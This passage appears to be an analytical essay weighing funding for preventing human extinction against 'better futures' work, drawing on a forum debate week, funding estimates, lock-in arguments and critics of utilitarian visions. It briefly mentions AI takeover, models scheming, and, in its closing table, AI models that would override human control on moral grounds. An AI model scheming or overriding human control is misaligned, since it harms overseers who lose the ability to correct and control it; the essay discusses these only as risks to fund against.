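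His case for looking for interventions is more persuasive. By his count, only about ten people work specifically on reaching a near-best future. He writes that if someone had pressed a button that halved the value of the world, at least 100 people should be checking whether anything could be done, even if the damage was probably permanent. At Forethought's cost of about $320,000 per position, 90 more people would cost $29 million a year, or 1.6% of what funders expect to give AI safety in 2026. Manheim's objection is a good reason to spend that money on finding and testing interventions before anyone spends much more.

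### Overlap between the two goals

Bentham's Bulldog lists 11 ways to improve the future, most of them from Forethought's series. At least five would also help humanity survive: slowing the rapid AI progress that AI itself could cause, regulating AI for safety, preventing models from scheming, preventing smaller catastrophes, and favouring the more responsible AI companies.

jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, objected to the debate week for this reason. He argued that few interventions clearly serve one goal and not the other, so settling the question would change little. He also worried that publicly weighing extinction against other losses would put off people who might otherwise support work on catastrophic risks. Another participant, Dan Keys, compared the two goals to the reasons for avoiding a serious car crash, which could kill you or could leave you with a much worse life. The same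 careful driving prevents both.

The size of the funding gap depends heavily on how overlapping work is counted. Suppose 5% of the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026 went to work that also improved the future in other ways. That would be $93 million, about twice the highest figure in the wide count of better futures funding. Adding it to that figure would bring better futures funding to $139 million, and AI safety funding would then be about 13 times as large instead of about 40.

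Donors still have to choose what to fund, however, because a grant to study whether AI systems can suffer does little to prevent a takeover, and a grant for keeping a model under human control may do little for the model's welfare. In *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) proposed using the Forum's debate week in March 2026 to discuss whether making AGI go well in general would help animals more than working directly on AI for animal welfare. He described this as a narrower version of the 2025 debate. Someone who thinks general AI safety would be enough for animals has less reason to fund separate work for them.

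One contributor to the 2025 debate thought projects that serve both survival and flourishing had more leverage over the future than projects aimed only at improving it. Projects that serve both can often get AI safety funding already, while the most neglected projects are those that do nothing for survival. A donor who relies on neglectedness alone would therefore choose projects that do nothing for survival, even if those that serve both goals did more good per dollar.

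### Survival first, flourishing later

Many people accept that flourishing matters but think it can wait. Thibaud Veron wrote in the 2025 thread that if humanity avoids extinction, plenty of people will have time to look after the future. Robi Rahman argued that new technologies are most likely to cause extinction soon after their invention, so effort should go first to surviving them. Greg Colbourn put the chance of extinction within five years at over 50% without further action, and thought many people on the other side would change their votes if they shared this estimate.

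MacAskill said that delay helps only if less urgent problems will get enough attention later. That depends on whether the decision is still open by then and whether enough people are working on it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that governments will not have settled the legal status of AI systems in ten years, and an independent 50% chance that enough people will be working on it by then. Waiting would have a 40% chance of success. A donor might still prefer to wait, but what they achieve for survival in the meantime would have to make up for the 60% chance that waiting fails.

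Rahman raised a difficulty with his own argument. Superintelligence is the main technology that might cause extinction, and the values that shape the future may be set in the same few years when the risk of extinction is highest. If so, there might be no later period in which to work on flourishing.

Bentham's Bulldog describes several ways in which early decisions could become permanent. In the past, a ruler's death has often allowed change, but a digital ruler would not have to die, and an AI system could keep carrying out a dead ruler's wishes. AGI could enforce a constitution or treaty for a very long time. People who design digital minds could choose their successors' values far more precisely than parents can. Once ships leave to settle other star systems, nobody may be able to call them back.

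In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium* (2025), a written discussion during the debate week, one participant worried that the effects of trying to change values and institutions would fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. He asked whether the case for better futures depended on some lock-in happening soon. Another participant replied that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than total extinction, either because AGI enforces institutions or because star systems prove easy to defend, which would let whoever arrives first keep them. The first participant's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely. Both relied on judgement and offered no model or data.

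The reply also suggested that a decision can matter without being permanent. For example, early laws on AI rights might be easy to repeal but still influence a later settlement that is hard to undo. This makes early work more valuable, but also harder to plan because people must predict a chain of events.

Leaving moral questions to wiser successors is also safer if someone works on keeping those decisions open. For example, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that agreements between countries should expire after a set period, so that AI enforcement does not make today's priorities permanent. People who favor waiting have good reason to fund such work now, because their successors will not be able to change decisions that have become permanent.

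### Disagreement about what is good

Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, but people disagree about what a good future would be. Tremlett gave this as a reason for favoring work to prevent extinction. He wrote that visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad to him today, whereas preventing extinction is good on most moral views. Other voters feared that efforts to improve the future would lock in the values of the people making them.

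Another commenter replied that the argument is self-defeating, because if people can't be trusted to recognise a good future, it is unclear why preserving the future should be so valuable. A defender of Tremlett's position could say that later generations will know more, but this assumes they will be free to use what they learn, and securing that freedom takes some of the work that MacAskill recommends. MacAskill calls a society in a position to reach a near-best future "viatopia". He considers it a better target than any detailed utopia because people can want to keep their options open and think carefully without agreeing on a destination.

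That reduces the disagreement but doesn't end it. People who want a religious or national tradition to last forever may not want everyone to reconsider it. Even if a process sounds neutral, someone has to decide who takes part, including whether AI systems do.

Ozzie Gooen thought much of this work involved competition for resources. For example, if utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, gain 5% more of the universe for their aims, everyone else gets 5% less. He voted 29% agree and thought it made sense to study a lot of this in private, though that might only make other people more suspicious. A symposium participant went further and described attempts to change the long-run future as power grabs by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified.

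Parker Whitfill began the week thinking that improving the future offered better opportunities than preventing extinction, because most people care about extinction and few are longtermists. He then linked to a counterargument that looking for causes only your own side values is a way of refusing to cooperate with everyone else. His vote moved from 29% disagree to 7% disagree. A cause that is short of money is clearly an opportunity when others have overlooked it, but less clearly so when they would oppose it if they understood it.

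The people who voted for better futures also disagreed among themselves. Some wanted a near-best future, others cared mainly about preventing suffering, and a few saw nothing bad in extinction itself. A programme to fill the galaxy with happy beings might appeal to the first group but alarm the others. Work on preventing dictatorship or cruelty to digital minds would have wider support.

### Critics outside effective altruism

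Some critics see certain ideas of flourishing as a threat to humanity. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to create it. Two months later, in the same magazine, Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

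The debate week gives some support to their concern. Under Tremlett's definition, it would not count as extinction if AI systems killed all humans and went on to live good lives. He told voters that if they thought this outcome was both bad and likely, that might be a reason to disagree with the statement. In the comments on his announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that what matters most is what self-copying spacecraft eventually fill the universe with, and that thinking only about this century or the solar system misses the point. Someone who reasons this way could regard the human population as a tiny part of the total.

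Such a person would not necessarily accept the risk Hendrycks describes. Stein-Perlman himself suggested preventing AI-enabled seizures of power as a way to reach the best outcome. Effective altruists who replied to Hendrycks in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* said their movement is almost obsessed with preventing extinction. They added that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, because AI systems may be incapable of wellbeing or may suffer. Even someone who wanted a universe of happy AI systems would first have to solve alignment, since a misaligned AI would pursue some other goal.

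The companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes a position between the two sides. Its page *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* supports the idea of one day creating minds that surpass humanity but calls wiping out humanity a grotesque tragedy. It also predicts that a superintelligence built in a hurry would leave the galaxies empty and lifeless, so rushing ahead would sacrifice humanity without producing the flourishing that was supposed to justify it.

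These replies show that valuing AI welfare does not commit anyone to replacing humanity. But some people at AI companies might still take that risk, and Hendrycks's argument requires only a few powerful people to do so. If he is right that a project does harm, its low funding is not a reason to give it more, because each extra dollar does more harm when the budget is small.

The criticism applies to some kinds of better futures work much more than others.

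| Work | How far the criticism applies |
|---|---|
| Planning to replace humanity with AI, or to fill space with digital minds whatever happens to humans | Fully |
| Legal rights for AI systems | Partly. A ban on cruelty leaves humans in charge, but votes or property for billions of AI systems might not. |
| AI character | Partly. It applies to models that would override human control on moral grounds, and much less to models that are honest and refuse to help with coups. |
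| Research on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer | Very little. The answer might be no, and people need it to judge whether the critics are right. |
| Preventing AI-enabled coups and sharing control of space | Hardly at all. This work tries to stop a few people or machines from deciding everyone's future. |

Research on digital minds makes up about 40% of the wide count of better futures funding, in both the low and high estimates. Most of the money would therefore be unaffected even if the critics were right about every project in that field. They would probably object to much less than 40%, since some of these projects only study whether AI systems are conscious.

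Williams's complaint about ties to the industry is different because it also applies to AI safety. Both fields seek donations from employees of AI companies. His concern therefore gives a donor little reason to prefer one field to the other, and a donor who shares it would do better to look at who funds each organisation and whether it could risk offending them.
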